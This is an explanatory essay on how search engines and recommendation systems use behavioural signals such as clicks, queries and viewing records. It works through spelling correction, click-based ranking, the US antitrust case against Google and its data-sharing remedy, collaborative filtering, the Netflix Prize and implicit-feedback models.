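# How Search and Recommendation Systems Shifted from Serving Users to Serving Advertisers, and the Evidence on Engagement Optimisation

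## What behavioural signals are and what is said to have happened to them

Search engines and recommendation systems are the programs that choose which web pages, videos, products and posts people see online. Both learn from behavioural signals, which are records of user actions that companies keep and use as evidence. These actions include typing a query, clicking a link, retyping a word, pausing over a video and buying a pair of boots. Many of the largest services are free to users and depend on advertising for income, and they use the same records to help choose which advertisements to show. According to a widely told history, companies first used the signals to serve users and later used them to serve advertisers.

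### One query and three uses

Suppose a shopper types "waterprof hiking boots" into a search engine. The engine shows results for "waterproof" and notes the correction. The shopper clicks the second link, returns after four seconds, then clicks the fifth and stays for several minutes.

That minor episode leaves a detailed record. In the US government's monopoly case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described Glue, one of the company's stores of such records, as essentially a "super query log". For each query, Glue contains the text, the language, any spelling correction, and the user's location and device type. It also contains the ten ordinary links and anything else shown on the page, such as images or a map, along with the user's clicks, hovers and time on the results page.

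One person's spelling mistake is poor evidence of anything. But if thousands of people type "waterprof" and then either retype the word or accept the correction and carry on, their records show which word they meant, and the next person who drops the letter gets the right results at once. This requires no information about who the earlier shoppers were.

A search engine copies pages from the web in advance and builds an index, roughly a list of which words occur on which pages. When a query arrives, the software interprets it, pulls candidate pages from the index and puts them in order. Google's *How results are automatically generated* lists the words of the query, the relevance and quality of each page, how easy the page is to use, and the searcher's location among the ranking factors. Google also uses aggregated records of what earlier searchers did, including their clicks, as evidence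 of relevance. The shopper's four-second visit to the second page is slight evidence that it doesn't answer this query well, and the long stay on the fifth is slight evidence that it does. Pages ranked this way, without anyone paying for their placement, are called organic results.

A recommendation system does a similar job without a query. It uses a person's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to watch, buy or click each film, product or post in a catalogue, and puts the most likely at the top. Here the shopper's record is used as evidence about the shopper, so a day later a shop's front page might offer trekking poles, and a video service might offer a film about long-distance trails. The guess can easily be wrong, since the boots may have been a present. Unlike the spelling correction, recommendation depends on linking the record to a particular person, or at least to a particular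 browser or device.

While a search engine ranks pages, a separate auction decides which advertisements appear on the same screen, in what order and at what price. Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, describes the steps. The software finds the advertisements whose keywords match the query closely enough and discards any that are ineligible, for instance because they target another country. It then removes those that fall below minimum quality standards and orders the rest by a score that Google calls Ad Rank. The auction runs again for every search.

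An advertiser's bid is the most it will pay for a click, and Google tells advertisers that the actual price is often lower. Since advertisers pay only for clicks, a high bid on an advertisement that nobody clicks earns the platform nothing. The platform therefore also predicts each advertisement's click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. In an invented example, one bootmaker bids $2.00 and its advertisement should draw 2 clicks per 100 showings, which makes each showing worth 4 cents to the platform. A rival bids $1.00 but should draw 5 clicks per 100 showings, worth 5 cents each, so it takes the better position with half the bid. Google's actual score also includes other factors, such as the quality of the page behind the advertisement.

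The misspelled query can affect this calculation in two ways. The shopper's clicks, pooled with other people's behaviour, help predict which advertisements people will click. Google also considers the search terms, location, device and other "user signals" when it scores the competing advertisements at that moment.

### Objectives, proxies and experiments

Each of these programs sorts a list to maximise a quantity that engineers choose, called the ranking objective. It might be predicted clicks, predicted purchases, expected minutes of viewing, expected revenue, or a weighted mixture of these.

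The choice of signal can reverse the order of results, even when the software works equally well. Suppose a page headed "Hiking boots 90% off" draws 12 clicks per 100 showings, but only 2 of those visitors stay longer than a minute. A careful review of the same boots draws 6 clicks per 100 showings, and 5 of those visitors stay that long. Ranking by clicks puts the discount page first, while ranking by long visits puts the review first.

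The shopper presumably wanted boots that keep the water out for a few winters, and neither number measures that. No search engine can observe it when ranking results, so its engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly. A click is an easily collected proxy for usefulness. A long visit is probably a better one, though people also linger on pages that confuse them. Companies can also pay people to rate results. The court noted that Google trained a ranking model called RankEmbed on search logs and scores from human raters, whom Google uses to measure the quality of organic results.

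A proxy may match the goal when engineers first adopt it, then become less accurate as people try to raise it. Once clicks decide the ranking, anyone who wants visitors has a reason to write headlines that attract clicks, whatever the quality of the page. Companies also use proxies for their own goals, such as this month's advertising revenue for long-run profit. A company that tries too hard to raise that revenue could drive away the users its profit depends on.

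Companies run A/B tests to choose between two versions of a system. Software randomly assigns users to version A or version B, and analysts compare the groups on some measure. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other respect, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. The effects are often tiny, so detecting them takes many users. Suppose 3.0% of people click under A and 3.1% under B. With a million people in each group, that gap is about four times the typical size of a chance difference. With ten thousand in each, it could easily be due to chance.

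Auctions go through the same process. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) includes a system for reporting changes to Google's search advertising auction. The system exempts experiments, which Google generally runs on a fraction of its search advertising traffic, but covers changes that result from them.

A/B testing can also introduce an objective indirectly. If a company runs thousands of tests and keeps whichever versions raise revenue, it is optimising the product for revenue, even if revenue appears nowhere in the ranking code.

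Short tests can miss effects that take months to appear. Suppose a company adds a fourth advertisement above the organic results, and revenue rises during a two-week trial. Users who find the page worse may take months to start searching less often or habitually skipping the advertisements. To detect such effects, companies usually use a holdout group. They give the change to nearly everyone but withhold it from a small random group of users for a long time, perhaps a year, and then compare that group with the rest. They can also withhold a whole year's changes from one group to measure their combined effect. Holdout groups still miss some effects. For example, if websites rewrite their pages to suit a new ranking, the holdout group sees the rewritten pages too, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the rewriting.

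### The claim about what happened

The widely told history describes three successive uses of behavioural signals. Companies first used them to improve the service for everybody, with spelling correction as the standard example, then to work out what each person likes, and later to serve advertisers at the expense of the users who had supplied the signals. The best-known account of such a shift is by the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff (2019), who dates Google's to late 2000 in *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance*. Google's founders had warned in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users. This history remains to be tested, and it combines a sequence of events with a judgement about harm and a theory of the cause.

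All three uses continue today, although the word "stages" suggests that each stopped when the next began. Google (2026) says in its current privacy policy that it analyses frequently misspelled search terms to improve its spell-checking, uses people's past activity for recommendations and customised search results, and may show advertisements for sports equipment to someone who searches for "mountain bikes". In 2025, the court described user-interaction data as the raw material that Google uses to improve search.

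A privacy policy is weak evidence of a company's priorities because it lists the uses of data without showing how much each one matters to the company. Still, the policy is enough to rule out the crudest version of the history, in which service to users simply ended. A more defensible version concerns what happens when the uses conflict. Often they don't. Interpreting "waterprof" more accurately, for example, improves the organic results and also brings up more suitable advertisements. The uses do conflict at the top of the screen, where every added advertisement pushes the organic results further down.

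"Serving advertisers" is also imprecise, because at least three parties have a stake in the results page, and any two of them can want different things.

The conflict of interest is most obvious between the user and the advertiser. A shopper wants the boots that suit them best for the money, while each bootmaker wants to sell its own. The user's conflict with the platform (the company that runs the search engine or the feed) is less direct. The platform earns money when the shopper clicks an advertisement and nothing directly when they click an organic result, but it also needs them to come back.

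Finally, advertisers buy from platforms, and the two disagree about price. *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice, contains extracts from the court's August 2024 ruling. The court found that Google had profitably raised its prices for search text advertisements substantially above the competitive level. It also found that the product had got worse for advertisers, who received less information about the searches behind their advertisements and could no longer opt out of keyword matching. A platform can evidently gain at its advertisers' expense, so any decline in service to users did not necessarily benefit advertisers.

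These interests also often coincide. If an advertisement leads the shopper to the right boots at a fair price, all three parties benefit. Anyone who says a system is pursuing the wrong goal therefore has to specify whose goal they mean.

With the parties separated, the history comes apart into three questions, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

Patents, internal documents, sworn testimony and dated product launches can show what a company did with its logs and when, and so whether its use of the signals changed.

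A change in how behavioural signals are used doesn't show whether results got worse for users, since advertising might fund a better search engine than anyone could otherwise offer for free. Finding out requires a defensible measure of "worse" and a comparison, either of similar queries in different years or of similar users who saw more and fewer advertisements. Comparisons over time are harder to interpret because the web also changes. If spammers fill it with pages written to rank well, results may get worse even while the search engine improves.

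If results did get worse, optimisation is only one possible cause. Executives may have knowingly decided to sell more of the page, or a company with no serious rival may have stopped spending on quality. A company may also have optimised its ranking system for a proxy, such as clicks, past the point where the proxy still tracked what people wanted, without anyone there intending the result. In that last case the system fails to achieve even the company's own goal, and a better measure might fix it. If the system raised revenue exactly as the company wished, the harm to users comes from a conflict of interest, and a more accurate measure of user satisfaction would change nothing unless the company had some reason to act on it. The two cases can look identical from outside. Evidence of what a company did after its own tests showed that a profitable change made the service worse would help to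 tell them apart.

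## Signals used to improve the service: spelling correction and ranking by clicks

Spelling correction, the usual example of behavioural signals improving a service for everyone, is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Spelling correction from query logs

A search engine that receives "waterprof" has to work out what the person probably meant. It compares several candidates, including the possibility that the person typed exactly what they intended, and picks the candidate c with the highest value of

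P(c) × P(q given c)

where q is the typed query. P(c) is the share of all searches in which people want c, and P(q given c) is the share of those people who type q. What matters is the chance that someone who typed q meant c. By Bayes' rule, that chance equals the product above divided by P(q), the share of all searches in which people type q. Since P(q) is the same for every candidate, leaving it out doesn't change the winner. The computer scientist Peter Norvig explained the rule in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (2007), after two engineers told him that Google's corrections amazed them and he found that they had little idea how the process worked.

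Suppose a log of 10 million searches includes 20,000 by people who want "waterproof". Of these, 600 type "waterprof" and then retype it or accept a correction. Another 10 people type "waterprof" because they are looking for a small company with that name.

| Candidate | P(c) | P(q given c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterproof | 20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.002 | 600 / 20,000 = 0.03 | 0.00006 |
| waterprof (the company) | 10 / 10,000,000 = 0.000001 | 10 / 10 = 1 | 0.000001 |

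The engine corrects the word and is right 60 times out of 61. If the company became popular and 1,000 people in the log were looking for it, its score would rise to 0.0001. The engine should then leave the word alone, without anyone having to edit a dictionary.

In this example the product only recovers a comparison of 600 people with 10, but estimating P(c) and P(q given c) separately helps with misspellings that hardly anyone has made before. If the log contains no instance of "cramponns", the engine can still estimate P(c) from searches for "crampons" and P(q given c) from how often people double a letter in other words.

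People also search for names and products that no dictionary lists, so a spelling corrector for queries can't simply flag every unknown word. Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge*, instead used the query log as the guide to what people type. Their program, developed at Microsoft Research, replaced a query with a similar string that was more likely according to the log, then repeated the process on the result. In one of their examples, "anol scwartegger" became "arnold schwartnegger", then "arnold schwarznegger", and finally "arnold schwarzenegger", where the program stopped because it found nothing better.

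The first string differs from the last by too many letters for a program that allows only small changes to correct it in one step. But other people had misspelled the actor's name less badly, so the program could reach the correct spelling through their versions. A patent application by Cucerzan and Brill describes using the frequencies of single words and of pairs of neighbouring words. The pairs supply context, since "crd" probably means "cord" after "power" and "card" after "video".

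This method assumes that more people type the correct spelling than any one misspelling. That is usually true, but it could fail for a name that most people misspell.

Spelling correction is the standard example of a service that improves by watching its users, though it now needs less user data. Google built its corrector from the ways people misspell words in queries and in text across the web, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which held Google to be an illegal monopolist. The court also found that newer AI methods had improved spelling correction without relying on user data. Neeva, a small search company, built its corrector with machine learning instead of depending entirely on logs.

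### What a click says about a result

The records are harder to interpret when the engine uses them to rank pages than when it uses them to correct spelling. Someone who accepts a spelling correction has more or less confirmed it, but someone who clicks the top result may have done so mainly because it was at the top.

Higher-ranked results get more clicks partly because more people look at them, an effect called position bias. Suppose 90 of every 100 searchers look at the first result, a shop's page, and only 30 look at the fifth, a review. The shop gets 27 clicks and the review gets 15, but only 30% of the people who looked at the shop's result clicked it, compared with 50% for the review. An engine that ranked by raw clicks would keep the shop first, and the extra clicks it got from being there would seem to justify its rank.

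In *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proposed getting round the problem by treating clicks as comparisons between results rather than as scores for each one. If a person reads down the page, skips the second result and clicks the third, that suggests they preferred the third to the second. In his example, a user clicks the first, third and seventh results. This gives five comparisons: the third over the second, and the seventh over the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The click on the first result gives none, because no result was above it.

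A learning program can then adjust the weight the engine gives each feature of a page, such as a query word in its title, until the ranking agrees with as many of these comparisons as possible. Joachims tested the method on a search engine that combined results from several others. After training on a couple of hundred examples, the engine gave its small group of users better results than Google did.

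The comparisons are themselves biased, because each one favours a lower result over a higher one. They can reveal mistakes in the ranking but never confirm that it is right. They also depend on people reading from the top down and judging each result by its title and extract before seeing the page.

An engine can also measure position bias directly by swapping the first and fifth results in a small random share of searches. If the same pages get three times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, the engine can count each click in fifth place as three. The review's 15 clicks then become 45, more than the shop's 27. But some people see a worse order during the experiment, and a search engine with few users needs a long time to collect enough swaps.

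### Navboost and the other uses of Google's logs

Google's internal documents describe much the same reasoning in plainer terms. One that the District Court quoted reads, "If a document gets a positive reaction, we figure it is good." The court found that user data improved quality at every stage of the search process, starting well before ranking.

The first stage is crawling, the copying of web pages for the index. User data helps Google decide which sites to visit and how often, so it visits a widely read newspaper more often than a page nobody reads. Google then sorts the copies into tiers of its index and rebuilds a tier more often if it needs fresh information. Records of queries show which subjects the index has to cover. Witnesses disagreed about the role of clicks in indexing. One called them not particularly important, while another thought they helped Google decide which pages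 to keep.

Google uses its logs to correct the spelling of queries and add synonyms. A system called Query-based Salient Terms has learned which terms should appear prominently on pages relevant to a query. For "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue", one such term is "White House".

Navboost, one of Google's most important ranking systems, records which pages people clicked after each query. It works much like a giant table, where the entry for "waterproof hiking boots" would show how searchers responded to each page. Until 2017, Google trained Navboost on 18 months of user data, and since then it has used 13 months. The court found that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google does in those 13 months. Google therefore collects roughly 16 times as much per month.

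A table of past clicks can't help with a query that nobody has typed before, so Google added systems that generalise from past queries to new ones. These used about a billion training examples, compared with up to a trillion for the older systems. In its September ruling on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that one of the newer systems, RankEmbed, gave better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of their data.

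Even so, Google kept Navboost. By the trial in late 2023, a language model called MUM had reached what one Google engineer described as essentially human-level performance on some measures of ranking. Google used MUM alongside the older systems, which still did better in some respects, such as keeping results up to date. Sridhar Ramaswamy of Neeva testified that choosing the most relevant pages "still benefits enormously from query click information". His evidence carries some weight because Neeva had tried hard to build a search engine with less click data.

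### Better results and a longer lead

All this benefited both Google and its users. According to the 2024 findings, Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices.

The difference matters most for unusual searches. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified at the trial, analysed 3.7 million distinct phrases that people had typed into Google or Bing in one week. Of these, 93% were typed only into Google, 4.8% only into Bing, and about 2% into both. A single week somewhat exaggerates the gap, since Bing would receive more of Google's phrases over a year. But rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct ones, according to a Google document cited in the September 2025 opinion.

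The court described a loop in which more data improves the results, better results attract more users, and those users supply more data. The users also attract advertisers, whose money pays for further investment and for deals that bring in still more users. The first half of this loop is close to what Zuboff calls the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle". The loop runs in reverse for a small rival, whose poor answers to unusual questions drive away the people whose searches would have improved them.

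Nothing in the loop is illegal in itself. The court objected to the exclusive contracts under which Google paid Apple, other device makers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. These contracts steered half of all US queries to Google, along with the records of what those searchers did. The court said the contracts had not created the network effects or people's habit of sticking with the preset search engine.

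It is harder to say how much the extra data improved the results. The comparison with seventeen years of Bing's data measures quantity, and a search engine with sixteen times the data isn't sixteen times better. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, testified that each additional piece of data adds less value as the total grows. The court accepted that returns diminish but found no clear point where this begins. It also reasoned that Google would not pay to store so much data unless the data were worth the cost. That inference is fair, but Google cut Navboost's training data from 18 months to 13, which suggests that the oldest records were adding little. For a small search engine, even a modest amount of new data can noticeably improve results.

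Google first used behavioural signals, such as clicks, to improve its search results. This helped its users, at least in the short run, and also made Google harder to compete with, even without targeted advertising. People who used Bing or DuckDuckGo got worse results for rare queries, partly because those search engines had seen so few of them. In the longer run, Google's users may have lost out too, because a company without serious rivals has less reason to keep improving.

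### The order to share the data

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated Google's store of user data as a gain from its illegal contracts and ordered the company to share part of it. The court's Final Judgment, entered on 5 December 2025, lets approved competitors obtain the user data used for Glue and RankEmbed at marginal cost. The Glue data includes the clicks that Navboost uses. Google must provide the user data for both systems at least twice during the judgment's six-year term. It must also provide a list of the pages in its web index, with a spam score for each page and the time Google last visited it.

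Google keeps its algorithms and ranking signals. It also keeps its advertising data, because the court saw too little evidence that sharing it would increase competition. Google objected that rivals could use the click data to copy its rankings, and its expert witness testified that they could train a language model to mimic them. In its September opinion, the court called this concern overstated. The expert had acknowledged that he looked at whether rivals could improve their systems, which the order was meant to help them do, and not at whether they could match Google's quality.

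The recipients can include AI companies whose products answer questions on a wide range of subjects. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (December 2025), which explains the judgment, requires recipients to show every year that they still plan to compete. They may not sell the data or pass it on without permission. Google must also supply each recipient with ready-made search results for up to 40% of its US queries in the first year, with the share shrinking over five years.

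Privacy safeguards may make the click data less useful. A query about a rare illness from someone in a small town can identify that person even without a name. Experts for both sides agreed that people could be protected, for example by releasing a record only when enough others share the same details. But such a rule tends to remove rare queries, which competitors need most. When Google shared search data under a European law, its privacy filters excluded 99% of queries, according to testimony the court cited. The American order could produce a similarly thin dataset. The judgment leaves the choice of safeguards to the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and the states), advised by a technical committee.

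In January 2026, Google asked the judge to postpone the data sharing during its appeal, warning that it could never recover trade secrets once it had disclosed them. The Business Times' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* reports that Google was willing to obey most of the other requirements in the meantime. The judge refused in May because any sharing was still months away. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that the plaintiffs must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and that Google can then ask again.

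In its opening brief, also filed in May, Google argued that it had won its customers "fair and square". It said that Apple and Mozilla had been free to choose a rival, and that no evidence showed they would have done so without the contracts. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* reports that Google also wants AI firms excluded from receiving the data, arguing that their products didn't exist in the period covered by the case. This second argument concerns only who should receive the data and doesn't dispute its value.

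The government has also appealed. By July its lawyers were asking the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October the states asked for a ban on payments for default placement, arguing that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past misconduct (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

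Preparations for the sharing have been slow, and the judge voiced concern about the delays on 30 October, nearly a year after the judgment (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In mid-November the technical committee told him that it was feasible to give AI companies Google's ready-made results under controls that would stop them from using the results for "grounding", which means basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved material (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear oral argument in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

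## Signals used to infer what one person wants

Spelling correction can rely on other people's records because nearly everyone who types "waterprof" wants the same word. But people who type "good films" want different films, so the most popular answer is wrong for many of them. To personalise the results, a system needs a record of each person's behaviour and some reason to treat it as evidence of taste.

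### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from the recorded tastes of other people, without examining the items themselves. An early system, GroupLens, did this for Usenet, a collection of more than 8,000 online discussion groups whose readers complained that few articles were worth their time. Readers rated each article from 1 to 5, and the software predicted their ratings for articles they had not yet opened, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, *GroupLens*, 1994).

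In this invented example, the software has to predict Ana's rating of article 4.

| Reader | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cal | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

It begins by measuring how far Ana agrees with the others, using a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1. All three readers average 3 on the first three articles. Ben goes above and below his average on the same articles as Ana, so their correlation is 1, even though his ratings are milder. Cal does the opposite, so his correlation with her is −1. The software then takes Ana's average and adjusts it by how far each of the others' ratings of article 4 departs from his own average, weighted by the correlations:

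3 + [1 × (5 − 3) + (−1) × (2 − 3)] / (1 + 1) = 4.5

Cal's low rating raises the prediction for Ana, because she tends to like what he dislikes. Three shared articles are far too few for a real prediction, since two strangers' ratings could easily match on three articles by chance.

The assumption behind the method was open to doubt. Resnick and colleagues cited an earlier study that found very little agreement among five people's tastes in news stories. They suggested that people might share some interests and not others, so they kept a separate table for each discussion group. This let the system treat two readers as agreeing about technical articles but not about jokes. Four people who tried an early version said its predictions matched their interests fairly well after a start-up period, which is thin evidence. Miller, Riedl and Konstan later ran a seven-week trial with 250 users and more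 than 20,000 articles.

GroupLens also relied on readers to rate articles without pay. A rating mostly helps other readers, so each person does better by waiting for someone else to read the bad articles first. In the small trial, a busy group about films produced more articles than the four participants were willing to divide among themselves, and they dropped the group. The software also recorded how many seconds each reader spent on an article, which required no effort from the reader, but it didn't use these times in its predictions.

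*Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (Linden, Jacobi and Benson, 2001), a patent that Amazon filed in September 1998, describes a way to make recommendations without ratings. The method compares items instead of customers, and treats two books as similar if many of the same people bought both.

A plain count of shared customers would favour bestsellers, because so many people buy them. In the patent's example, 300 people have bought item P, 300 have bought item X and 30,000 have bought item Y. P shares 20 customers with X and 25 with Y, but that is 6.7% of X's customers and only 0.08% of Y's. One common measure of similarity, the cosine, divides the number of shared customers by the square root of the product of the two items' customer totals. It gives 0.067 for P and X and 0.008 for P and Y, so X is the better match.

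Amazon's software computed a table of similar items about once a week. When a customer asked for recommendations, it looked up the list for each thing they had bought, added up the scores of any item that appeared on several lists, removed what they already owned and showed the items with the highest totals. According to Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, the shop had more than 29 million customers, and comparing each one with all the others took too long to do while somebody waited for a page. The look-up time depended only on how many items the customer had bought or rated, and the method worked with as few as two or three.

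The article calls the recommendations "targeted marketing" and reports that customers clicked on them and bought from them far more often than from banner advertisements or bestseller lists. At Amazon, learning people's tastes and selling to them were the same activity, which fits poorly with a history in which companies first used signals to learn tastes and only later to sell. The interests of shop and customer still coincided fairly well, because the scores came from other customers' purchases and did not include what a publisher might pay.

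### From ratings to behaviour

Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, made predicting ratings famous. In October 2006 it released 100 million anonymous ratings of one to five stars and offered $1 million to any team that could predict its members' ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. If a program is wrong by one star on one film and right on another, its error is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately.

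When Netflix awarded the prize in September 2009, it said that more than 40,000 teams from 186 countries had taken part. The winners, a merger of three rival teams, submitted their entry 24 minutes before the contest closed. *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009) reports that they reduced the error by 10.06%, to 0.8567. Cinematch must therefore have started at about 0.95, so nearly three years of competition reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

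Netflix never put the winning entry into service. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside the company, explains that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort of running hundreds of blended models. Netflix did use two algorithms from the entry that had won a smaller prize after the first year. By the end of the contest, its engineers were also working on a different problem. Amatriain calls the rating error a "proxy question", chosen because it was easy to measure. Members wanted something good to watch that evening, and someone who would give a long documentary five stars may not choose to watch it after work.

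Ratings were also noisy, because people rate the same film differently on different days, and many members rated hardly any films. When Netflix awarded the prize, it announced a second contest to predict the tastes of people who seldom or never rated films, using their age, postcode and past choices. Past choices are a form of implicit feedback, which is evidence taken from behaviour rather than from ratings or answers. By 2013 Netflix was using what members played, searched for, scrolled past and added to their queues, alongside several billion ratings.

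Quartz places the change in 2017, when Netflix dropped star ratings, but Amatriain's account shows that it was well under way years earlier. Netflix still asked members for their opinions after 2017, using thumbs up and thumbs down instead of stars. In a test on hundreds of thousands of members, thumbs had drawn 200% more ratings than stars, according to remarks by a Netflix executive that Boykis quotes. Netflix's standard of success had changed more than its practice of asking for ratings. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes A/B tests in which the company judged new algorithms by whether members kept subscribing and by how much they used the service over the medium term.

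*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki et al., 2025) found that most of the extra viewing from personalised recommendations on Netflix came from matching titles to the right people, rather than from exposure alone. The gains were largest for titles of middling popularity. This is good evidence that past behaviour helps predict what people will watch, though watching more doesn't necessarily mean they are more satisfied.

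### A model of implicit feedback

Unlike star ratings, viewing records don't show what people dislike. Someone who has never watched a programme may hate it or may never have heard of it. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) dealt with this by splitting each record into a guess about the viewer's preference and a level of confidence in that guess. They built their model for a television service that had no user ratings.

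Let r be the number of times a viewer has watched a programme, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

c = 1 + αr

where α sets how quickly confidence grows with viewing. A value of 40 worked well in their tests.

| What the viewer did | r | Preference p | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switched off after a tenth | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
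| Watched it once to the end | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched it ten times | 10 | 1 | 401 |

The model gives each viewer a list of numbers, x, and each programme a list of the same length, y, usually 20 to 200 numbers long. It predicts a viewer's preference for a programme by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, written x·y. A viewer with (0.9, 0.1) and a programme with (0.8, 0.3) give 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, but one might turn out to track a taste for crime drama because that helps explain who watches what.

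Training consists of finding the lists that make this total as small as possible, added up over every pairing of a viewer with a programme:

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)

The part after λ penalises large numbers, which stops the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. The first part penalises wrong predictions in proportion to confidence. Suppose the model predicts 0.75 for a programme that the viewer has watched once to the end. The error is 0.25, and its square times 41 adds about 2.6 to the total. If the viewer has never watched the programme, the error is three times as large but adds only about 0.56. High predictions for unwatched programmes therefore carry a small penalty, which is necessary because those are the programmes the system recommends.

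The total covers billions of pairings, so the software minimises it in alternating steps. It holds the programmes' numbers fixed and uses a formula to find the best numbers for each viewer, then holds the viewers' numbers fixed and solves for the programmes. About ten rounds are usually enough.

Hu and colleagues trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes and tested it on the following week, leaving out programmes that people had already watched. They ranked all the programmes for each viewer, then measured how far down the ranking the programmes that the viewer went on to watch appeared. A random ranking would put these programmes halfway down on average. Ranking by popularity put them 16.5% of the way down, and the full model put them 8.4% of the way down. A version with 100 numbers per list achieved 8.6%, compared with 10.5% for the same version without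 the confidence weights, so separating preference from confidence improved the predictions.

The model cannot record regret. Any viewing sets p to 1, and more viewing only raises the confidence. Finishing a dreadful film therefore counts as stronger evidence of liking it than switching it off after ten minutes, even if the viewer wishes they hadn't watched it. Regret could show up later if the viewer avoided similar films, but each avoided film has a confidence of 1, so it would take 41 of them to weigh as much as the one they finished. Engineers can set a minimum viewing time so that ten minutes no longer counts as a preference, but films that people finish and regret would still count.

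Amazon's formula had the same gap, even though the shop collected ratings. In the 1998 patent, the software treated a purchase as a rating of 5 and used the customer's actual rating only for items they had not bought. If a customer bought a book and rated it 1, the software still recommended similar books.

### Google's personalised search

Google began using people's search histories to adjust their results in February 2007, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs Freak Out* (2009). This applied only to people who had signed in, and Search Engine Watch's *Google Enables Personalizes Search for Signed-Out Users* (2009) adds that they also needed to have Web History switched on. Search Engine Land's *Google Ramps Up Personalized Search* describes a change that tied the service to opening a Google Account, and warns readers who don't want Google to record their searches to be careful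 when signing up for other services such as Gmail.

On 4 December 2009 Google extended personalised results to people who had not signed in. It used a cookie, a small file that identifies a browser, to link up to 180 days of queries and clicks. People who did not want personalised results now had to opt out, according to eWeek's *Google Opens Personalized Results to All*.

Stone (2009), in *Google Customizes More of Its Search Results*, gives the example of someone who consistently favours one sports site and then sees it near the top of their results for sports searches. Personalised search uses clicks to infer what the person prefers, whereas Navboost uses them to assess the page.

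The size of personalisation's effect on results is harder to establish than its direction. If an outsider runs the same query at the same moment in two browsers, one with months of history and one with none, the results may also differ because of location or because Google is running an experiment on one of them. A fair test also compares two browsers with no history and counts only the difference beyond theirs as personalisation. The effect should also vary a great deal between queries, since years of clicks on a sports site are no help when the same person first searches for a plumber.

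### Which inferences are safe

Presents are the simplest case in which a purchase misleads. Suppose a woman buys her father a book about sea fishing. Amazon's formula would treat it as a favourite of her own, and because the formula counted recent purchases up to twice as much as old ones, Amazon might keep recommending fishing books to her for some time. The same signal is useful while she is still choosing. Linden and colleagues pointed out that if a customer has put several possible Father's Day presents in the basket, recommendations based on the basket will tend to suit the father. The inference is fairly safe if the system drops it once she has finished shopping for the present, because the purchase is good evidence of what she was shopping for but poor evidence of her own tastes.

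When several people share an account, its history supports predictions about what someone in the household will watch, but a system can mistake it for one person's taste. Amatriain says that when Netflix recommends films to "you", it means everyone in the household, and that it deliberately mixes its suggestions to suit different people. Hu and colleagues expected their television model to make better predictions for people who watched more, because it had more data about them, but it did about equally well for everyone except those with almost no history. They suspected that the heaviest viewers were several people sharing one television. If a father watches violent thrillers and his daughter watches cartoons, a system could score a violent cartoon higher than anything either of them would choose.

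Several of these errors shrink as the evidence grows. One fishing book among fifty novels makes little difference, and a viewer who falls asleep in front of the television does so during different programmes. Hu and colleagues reasoned that a single event can have many causes unrelated to taste, while a repeated one is more likely to reflect the viewer's opinion. They also discounted programmes that came on after the one a viewer had chosen, so that the third in a row counted for half and the fifth for almost nothing.

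More clicks do not correct a mistaken inference about what a reader likes if they all have the same misleading cause. Someone who despises a politician may open every article about him, read to the end and come away angry each time. His record is identical to an admirer's, and every further click raises the model's confidence that he likes such articles. The clicks can safely be taken as evidence that these headlines get his attention, but a low rating would reveal more about whether he is glad of that than another hundred clicks.

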